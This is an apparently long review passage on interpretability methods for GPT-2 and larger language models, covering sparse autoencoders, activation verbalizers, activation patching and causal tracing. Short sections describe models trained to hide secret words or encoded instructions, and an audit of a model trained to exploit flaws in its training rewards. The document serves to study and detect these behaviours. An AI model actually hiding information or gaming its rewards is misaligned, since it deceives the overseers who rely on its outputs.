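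If SAE latents correspond to the units GPT-2 computes with, changing the right latents should change one fact without changing related facts. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested this with 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could identify correctly. For example, copying only the "country" latents from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Toronto" should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

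They trained a mask to choose which features to copy, and scored each method by averaging how often the country changed correctly and how often the continent stayed the same. For comparison, they used the individual dimensions of the residual stream and distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns directions for this task. The last two columns of the table give the share of facts that GPT-2 small still got right when they replaced its activation with the reconstruction and changed nothing else.

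| Features | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Facts kept, layer 1 | Facts kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS (supervised) | 94 | 94 | 100% | 100% |
| Plain columns | 71 | 73 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 | 95% | 88% |
| Bloom's L1 SAE | 43 | 64 | 56% | 77% |
| Apollo's SAE, trained to preserve predictions | 54 | 44 | 67% | 83% |
| Apollo's SAE, trained to preserve later layers too | 59 | 44 | 1% | 84% |

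The plain columns are a weaker baseline than their score of 71 suggests. At layer 1, the mask replaced 89% of them, after which the country changed correctly 96% of the time but the continent stayed correct only 46%. Copying the entire row would probably give similar figures, since the continent stays correct whenever the two cities are on the same one. The OpenAI SAE did barely better, at 95% and 51%, so it hardly separated the two facts.

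DAS, a linear method, can separate the two facts, so the failure is due to the SAEs rather than GPT-2 small. In the table, the SAE that kept 1% of the facts still produced the right new country 86% of the time after an edit, which is hard to believe and suggests a fault somewhere in the test. The study covers only one pair of facts and four SAEs, all from 2024.

### Splitting and absorption

The researcher chooses the number of latents, and this choice affects which features appear. In a larger SAE, several specific latents may replace a general one, an effect called feature splitting. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) describes an example from Pythia-160M, in which a latent for plants in a small dictionary corresponds to separate latents for species, cultivation and flowers in one four times as large. Splitting is harmless if one wants more detail, but it means no single dictionary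 size gives the true list of features.

Absorption is a more serious problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words starting with "L" that fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific "lion" latent activates instead.

The sparsity penalty favors latents that combine features that occur together. Suppose the model represents "starts with L" along (1, 0) and "lion" along (0, 1), so that the token "lion" has the activation (1, 1). Two latents with those directions would each have the value 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "lion" latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation with a value of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to $1.41\lambda$ and leaves the "L" latent off. Someone using the "L" latent to detect words starting with "L"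 would then find that it works on most of them but fails on "lion" for no apparent reason.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, and 30% between larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one SAE.

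Earlier studies of GPT-2 found more overlap between training runs, with over 90% of latents shared. Those SAEs were smaller and used the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed on GPT-2 that L1 training gives more overlap than TopK, though TopK gives better reconstructions.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, although its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model actually uses.

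Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns and matter little individually. Unstable features can also reflect a subspace that recurs across SAEs. For example, one SAE might represent a plane with feature directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. No direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, yet both sets span the same plane.

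Choi and colleagues attribute part of the instability to the encoder. As in the triangle example, its single pass can miss a feature that is present, and training then adjusts the directions to fit the wrong code. Their method drops the encoder and searches for the best sparse code for each activation separately, which takes more computation.

The first test of the new method used artificial data with known feature directions. When the data had 3,072 true directions in 768 dimensions, an ordinary TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 true directions, the similarity fell to 0.18, but the SAE still explained 40% of the variance. An SAE can therefore produce a fair reconstruction even when almost all its features are wrong. The new method recovered nearly all the directions in both cases.

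On real activations, including those of GPT-2 small at layer 9, the average similarity between runs with different seeds was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Choi and colleagues also used 113 text classification tasks to test how well single latents detect known properties. For GPT-2 small, their latents had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for TopK SAEs, so the more repeatable features were not better detectors.

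### Plausible features in random networks

An untrained language model has learned nothing, so an SAE trained on its activations can't find learned concepts. This makes untrained models a useful control for interpretability methods in general. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control for SAEs, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

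A language model wrote an explanation for each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate that latent. Scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random versions of the largest model. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. When the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, scores fell to about chance.

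The last control suggests that the scores come from latents that track individual tokens. In a random network, the token "lion" still has the same embedding each time, and later layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a "lion" latent. Such a latent is easy to explain but doesn't reflect anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in the variety of tokens that activate each latent. This variety increased with depth in trained models, while most latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

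An SAE trained on a random network also scores well, so a high average score is no evidence that the latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small reflect what the model learned. This doesn't make the SAE worthless. Latents that respond to an idea across many different words are better evidence, and a latent whose removal changes the model's predictions in the expected way is stronger evidence still.

### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

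In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs usually did worse. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents as inputs to probes on the same 113 tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that these latents did no better than ordinary logistic regression. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes built on SAE latents were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds, and gave SAE research a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark built on Google's Gemma 2 models, a difference of means detected concepts better than SAE latents did, and prompting steered the model better.

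The main reply came from Peng and colleagues, also in 2025, who recommended using SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. All three comparisons started with a concept someone had already named and collected examples of. A supervised method can be fitted to exactly that concept, while an SAE depends on one of its latents happening to match it. But a probe can't be trained for a property that nobody has thought of.

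This is a good reply to the results on detection, and the circles in GPT-2 small are an example of such a discovery. But it doesn't address the results on seeds and random networks, which concern discovery. If a third of the latents appear in only one run out of nine, and plausible latents also appear in untrained networks, a new latent is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Most recently, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the learned features of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the models' own neurons. Many features were near copies of single neurons, with a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 in both what they read and what they write. In late layers, these copies typically made up around half of all feature activations.

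The copies were also more likely to recur when a transcoder was retrained. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with about 32,000 features, about 94% of the copies had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the other features. With a million features, only about 2% of all features had a match. The features that weren't copies also responded differently from the real MLP to small changes in the input, so a transcoder can give roughly the right output without computing it the way the model does.

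Neurons did at least as well as transcoders on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks in all eight models tested. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, then applying a trained linear correction, also preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although the reconstruction error was higher. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct apparently doesn't affect the model's output.

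Transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons for rare, specific patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked whether the passage that activated each one most contained the phrase. It did 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Neurons also became harder to interpret than transcoder features when the comparison included weaker activations. The models they tested have gated neurons, unlike GPT-2, so the results could differ on GPT-2 small.

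## Using language models to describe activations

A lens returns single tokens, and a sparse autoencoder returns directions that someone still has to label. Several newer methods insert an activation into a language model and have that model describe it in words. These descriptions are much easier to read, but a fluent model can write a convincing description that depends little on the activation.

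### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) moved an activation from one prompt into a second prompt designed to make the model generate a description of what the activation represents. One example shows how Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales".

1. Run Vicuna on the name and save the row for its last token after some layer, such as layer 6.
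2. Write a second prompt that lists three other subjects, each followed by a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run Vicuna on the second prompt and, at the same layer, replace the row for "x" with the saved row.
4. Let Vicuna continue the text. The pattern in the prompt leads it to write a description of whatever the inserted row represents.

| Layer of the saved row | Description that Vicuna wrote |
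|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates, her marriage and her charity work |

The last token belongs to "Wales", and attention gradually adds information from the words before it. Writing $\bar h$ for activations in the second run, the general operation is

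$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f\big(h^{\,\ell}_i\big).$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $f$ is the identity and $\ell^*$ is the last layer, so only the final readout follows.

The row may never have contained Diana's dates. Once a row identifies her, Vicuna's later layers can supply the dates and other facts about her from the model's weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information. The example is therefore good evidence of when the row identifies Diana, but it only weakly supports claims about which facts the row contains.

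The Patchscopes paper also compares its method with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. On identifying companies' chief executives, it scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the comparison favored Patchscopes, because its answer counted if it appeared after inserting the row at any of GPT-J's 28 layers, while the probe was scored on a single prediction. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training a probe.

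Since nobody has trained the model to read inserted activations, it can describe them incorrectly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Gong and colleagues that familiar word associations can override the content of the inserted activation. For instance, given an activation from a text about a blue banana, the model might describe the banana as yellow.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

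Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA in 2024, which trains the describer. Their data consists of synthetic conversations in which hidden instructions tell an assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The describer, a copy of the model under study, receives activations $h$ from the conversation and a question $q$, such as what tone the assistant takes. The instructions supply the correct answer $a$, and training makes that answer as probable as possible:

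$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, q,\, h).$$

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on more varied data. They combined Pan and colleagues' questions with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task in which the describer receives activations from up to 20 tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them. The combined dataset had about a million examples. They trained describers for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

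An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. Early in the oracle's computation, the software adds an activation $v$ to each placeholder's row $h$, after scaling it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of 20 copies of Gemma gives hints about one secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In a test where Llama follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best such method scored 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

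Activation oracles answer questions even when they have no basis for an answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested four oracles on secret words in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* and found that an oracle's stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether its answer was correct. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed.

### Natural language autoencoders

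Both kinds of question-answering need examples with known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor has to rebuild $h$ from that text alone. Training minimises

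$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z\sim\text{AV}(\cdot\mid h),$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, so the team first trained both parts on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5 about what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this warm start, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60% to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly, so the descriptions don't seem to contain a hidden code.

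The most impressive result came from an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They then found such examples in the training data, confirming a prediction that could easily have failed.

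Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of claims about a text's themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, good reconstruction did not guarantee plausible descriptions. An NLA warm-started on deliberately false descriptions ended up explaining 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally. But a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had started at 21%. The false descriptions still quoted the text's last word correctly, and that word may account for much of the reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start kept only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token,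 explained 67% of the variance.

Bazzani and Mossing found a related problem with Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). After the first 100 training steps, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for dating a book or identifying the method behind a maths answer. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

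### Whether the description comes from the activation

A describer that receives GPT-2's activations for the Mary and John prompt might report that the next word is "Mary". It may have found GPT-2's prediction in the activations, or it may have recovered the prompt from them and worked out the answer itself. In the second case, which researchers call text inversion, the answer is not evidence of what GPT-2 had computed.

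In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) first tested a baseline that used no activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and a question about one of six kinds of fact from earlier tests, such as a country's currency. This baseline averaged 64%, the same as LatentQA, which uses activations, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored higher than both methods.

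Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from the activations and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method matched LatentQA on most of the tasks, so these tests can't show whether a describer recovers the model's conclusions or the prompt from the activations.

A better test uses facts that only the model under study was trained on. Li and colleagues trained Llama on biographies of fictional people and asked describers about these people. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin.

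| Biographies | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the person's name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| The same facts, shuffled between people | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented facts | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LatentQA did well only when it could make a good guess from a name like "Maria". With shuffled facts, the describers' answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the model had learned. Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the describer instead of the model under study. LatentQA then gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, although the activations couldn't have contained it. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

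The failures are harder to interpret than the false successes. When a model has processed only "My name is Maria Silva", Maria's favourite food may be in its weights but not yet in its activations, because little in the text so far requires it. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point in their reply. In their own version of the shuffled test, oracles for the open models scored about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, which suggests that they stored the facts in a fragile form.

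The Taboo result is stronger evidence for the oracles than the test with the encoded instruction, because the secret word appears nowhere in the text, while an oracle could in principle recover the encoded instruction from the activations and decode it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control by giving the same user message to three models that hide different words. A describer that only reconstructed the message could not tell the models apart.

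Text inversion also can't fully explain a result from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. If the descriptions had only repeated the text, the text should have worked at least as well. But training may have made the verbalizer a better judge of texts, so it would help to compare the verbalizer with a copy of Qwen trained to describe the texts directly.

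Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which NLAs and several other methods were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

The most direct test is to change the activation while keeping the input text the same. If the description changes to match, it must depend on the activation. The reverse test is to edit a description and check the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Opus 4.6's state at the end of a line of verse, where the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced everything related to rabbits with an equivalent for mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. Opus then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

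That edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, Opus was asked for an odd number, but a note in the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common, though neither word names a number. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something the model used, but it doesn't show that their other claims are correct.

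A verbalizer's descriptions may come from its own knowledge rather than the activations. In one audit, the target was a copy of Haiku 3.5 that had learned from a fictional Oxford paper how to exploit flaws in its training rewards. An auditing agent with an NLA could uncover this without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the target, so it had learned the paper's contents too. NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, so the activations must at least have prompted the verbalizer to mention them.

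### Describing GPT-2's activations

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on models with billions of parameters. *TinyNLA*, a small independent project, used a laptop and 20,000 samples to train an NLA on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It forces reconstructions to a fixed length, so a blind guess scores below zero.

| Text given to the reconstructor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Description of a different text | −0.321 |
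| None (blind guess) | −0.184 |
| Summary of the actual text | −0.099 |
| The verbalizer's description | 0.005 |

The descriptions closed about 16% of the gap between a blind guess and a perfect reconstruction, compared with 7% for summaries written with access to the text. They usually matched the situation in the text but got the names wrong. For example, the description for a passage about the civil war in Mali mentioned a conflict between Arab states.

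*TinyNLA* also added one of ten concepts, such as weddings or dogs, to GPT-2's activations without changing the text. The descriptions named the concept 41% of the time when it was faint and 95% when it was strong, compared with 12% to 16% after a random change to the activations' direction. The descriptions therefore draw on GPT-2's activations, at least for broad topics.

The GPT-2 reconstruction score needs more caution because some of it could come from information available without the activation. When the project moved to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the descriptions closed 43% of the gap, but a plain summary plus the current word closed 36% to 38% without using the activation.

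GPT-2 small would probably describe its own activations poorly. Patchscopes relies on the model to continue a pattern and to know facts about the subject, and the describing model in LatentQA has to understand questions. GPT-2 small answers questions about weekdays no better than chance even in plain text, so it is unlikely to answer them correctly about a vector. However, larger models don't always describe activations better. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' tests on Pythia, the smaller model described names better than the larger one.

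A larger model could describe GPT-2's activations instead, but it would first need a way to read them. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, accuracy on the currency questions was 0%, compared with 79% when Llama described its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains an adapter to translate between two models, but the adapter has about 241 million parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-2 small. A larger model would also contain far more knowledge than GPT-2, so its descriptions could easily attribute knowledge to GPT-2 that GPT-2 lacks.

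## Changing activations to test cause and effect

Researchers can use a lens, a probe or a written description to find information in GPT-2's activations. To test whether the model uses that information, they change an activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The result depends heavily on what they replace the activation with.

### Removing an activation

An ablation replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt. Researchers usually use zero, the activation's average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text (called resampling).

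Suppose a head in GPT-2 small writes 11 along some direction when the repeated name is "John" and 9 when it is "Mary". Setting the output to zero removes the information about the name, but also a constant of about 10 that later layers may rely on. The loss that the TransformerLens tutorial measured after zeroing a first-layer head may partly reflect the removal of such a constant. Replacing the output with its average, 10, removes only the information about the name. But the head never produces 10, and later layers may respond oddly to that value.

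Resampling replaces a head's output with one the head produced on another prompt. The results are noisy because the substitute sometimes matches the original by chance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore drew substitutes from 15 other prompts and averaged the results.

### Patching from one prompt into another

Activation patching takes the substitute from a carefully chosen second prompt. For the Mary and John example, the procedure has three runs.

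1. Run GPT-2 small on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to", so that the right answer is now "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one.

Let LD be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If it is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after patching, the restored share is

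$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.75.$$

The shares for different activations don't have to add up to 1, so a share of three quarters doesn't mean that the patched component does three quarters of the computation. For example, patching the last row after the final layer always restores everything, because the prediction depends only on that row. Patching the tenth row at the embedding layer also restores everything, because it changes the second "Mary" back to "John".

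Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary for it.

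| How the heads combine | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both A and B | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

A researcher who patches one head at a time in only one direction could therefore miss both of them.

### How the metric changes the answer

The restored share is 0.75 when measured by logit difference. If "Mary" and "John" are the only likely answers, other measures give different shares for the same patch.

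| Logit difference after patching | Share by logit difference | Share by probability of "Mary" | Share by whether "Mary" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |

Changes look larger when measured by probability if the two names are close to equally likely, and smaller if they are not. When measured by ranking, a change shows up only if one name overtakes the other.

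Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. In their corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was within the normal spread across heads, so they would have missed that head. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head stood out, though both were still visible in the logit difference.

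Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but it can give a misleadingly high score to a patch that only damages the model. If the patch left the model with no preference between the names, the difference would move from −3 to 0, giving a restored share of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately helps to reveal such damage.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the answer

Patching finds only the components whose activations differ between the two prompts. In the example, the next word in both prompts should be a name, so patching won't find components that help GPT-2 predict a name rather than a verb.

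The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which heads patching can detect. Suppose a head represents "the answer is the first name introduced". In the corrupted prompt above, the answer is the second name, so patching this head has an effect. If the corrupted prompt is instead "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer changes but is still the first name, so the head's activation stays the same and patching it has no effect.

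Zhang and Nanda saw a difference of this kind in GPT-2 small. When they changed only the repeated mention of a name, they found at most one of the three main heads that copy the answer. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, they found all three with almost every version of patching.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. This avoids having to write a second prompt, but it can put the model in a state that no real text would produce. On clean prompts, the three copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. After noise was added, they gave the names almost equal attention, 26% and 21%. Restoring the earlier heads that control them recovered the full logit difference when the prompt had been corrupted with a real name, but only about half of it when the prompt had been corrupted with noise.

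### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the patched activation. Path patching restricts the change to one connection by giving the new value to one chosen later component and the old value to all the others.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" into the row for "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Corrupting the embedding of "Peace" breaks the behaviour but doesn't show whether the head or the neuron depends on that word. Patching the paths separately would show that "Peace" matters only as an input to the neuron.

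Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look alike under ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

### Steering vectors

Instead of replacing an activation, researchers can add a fixed vector to it:

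$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{positive texts}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{negative texts}).$$

If adding $v$ at layer 6 makes GPT-2 small continue neutral sentences more cheerfully, $v$ is a steering vector for positive sentiment, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a method of control, separate from methods for locating the components behind a behaviour.

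A successful steering vector shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that GPT-2 normally uses it. A strong vector also weakens what was already in the row. If $\alpha v$ is as long as the row and at right angles to it, the sum is 1.41 times as long, so normalisation shrinks the row's original contents to 71% of their former size. Adding a random vector of the same length is a useful control because it has the same side effect.

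An edit is better evidence when it produces a specific change that would be hard to get by accident. The edits to Othello-GPT's representation of the board and the Jacobian lens swaps in Claude both produced changes of this kind.

### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

The best-known patching experiment on GPT-2 studied how the model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Space Needle". They then restored one activation at a time to its value from the run without noise. They called this method causal tracing.

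The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the row for the subject's last token after layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring rows at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which Meng and colleagues considered unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

The effect in the middle layers came mostly from the MLPs. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then restored a row in a low layer but held the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. This removed the low layers' effect, while holding attention fixed instead caused no similar loss. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

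Zhang and Nanda found that the size of the middle-layer peak depends on the method. The peak was two to five times as high when they added noise to the subject as when they replaced it with another real subject (for example, the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum). Using the logit difference instead of probability also made the subject's last token stand out less from its middle tokens.

Restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once, as Meng and colleagues did, also sharpened the peak. With five layers at a time, the peak was 1.75 times as high as the sum of the five separate effects. Meng and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence that a group of middle layers works together than that any single layer holds the fact. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that result was an illusion.

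### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their account with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. ROME could make GPT-2 XL say that the Space Needle was in Paris, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored. Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma 2 2B and chose to edit layers 3 to 10 based on the results.

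Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, showed that edits work just as well at layers other than those where causal tracing locates a fact. They applied causal tracing to 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

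ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But when Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. A check on GPT-2 XL led to the same conclusion.

A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the same running sum, the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh information from another. Tracing can still show where a fact appears during a run, but a successful edit is not evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer.

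### Sentiment in GPT-2 small

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, patched all 12 layers of GPT-2 small to find where the model processes sentiment. Hatua measured the effects with a linear probe on the final layer, which classified text as positive or negative with 95% accuracy.

In one set of tests, the two sentences differed in a single word, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and Hatua patched the activations at that word. Patching had the strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, with a peak at layer 0. A second set of 8,000 sentence pairs covered negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and other effects of context. In this set, layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects the polarity of words in early layers and integrates most context in later layers.

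Both patterns could come from the method. Patching a word's row in the earliest layers is almost the same as changing the word, so the effect should be nearly complete there. The effect should fall in later layers, once attention has copied the sentiment to other rows.

The opposite happens if the patch covers the row that the probe uses. At layer 11, such a patch gives the probe the other sentence's activation directly, so the effect is complete whatever the earlier layers did. After a patch at an earlier layer, attention can still bring back the original sentiment from other rows. A probe on the final layer would therefore make late layers look more important by construction, but only for patches that cover the probed row.

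Hatua doesn't state which positions the context tests patched. Patching the residual stream at every position would have given the same effect at every layer, because the rest of the computation depends only on it. The effect instead rose with depth, which suggests that the tests patched only some positions.

The study's own results also suggest that the method caused the difference between the two sets of tests. The context tests include pairs in which a strongly negative word replaces a strongly positive one, much like the pairs in the first set. Yet the effect peaked at layer 0 in the first set and at layer 11 in the context tests, which a difference between words and context can't explain.

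The counts are inconsistent too. The paper describes 14 kinds of context but reports results for 15, and it gives the 8 that peak at layer 11 as both 57% and 53% of the total. It lists one kind under both early and late peaks. It also reports that seven kinds peak in layers 0 to 2, but that layers 9, 10 and 11 are the three strongest for 13 of the 15.

The claim that GPT-2 integrates context late is plausible but needs a better test. One could patch the activations at the negating word and at the last token separately, and measure the relative probabilities GPT-2 assigns to next words such as "good" and "bad" instead of a probe's output.

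### When later components compensate

Ablating an important component sometimes does little harm because later components make up for the loss. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where backup heads took over after an ablation.

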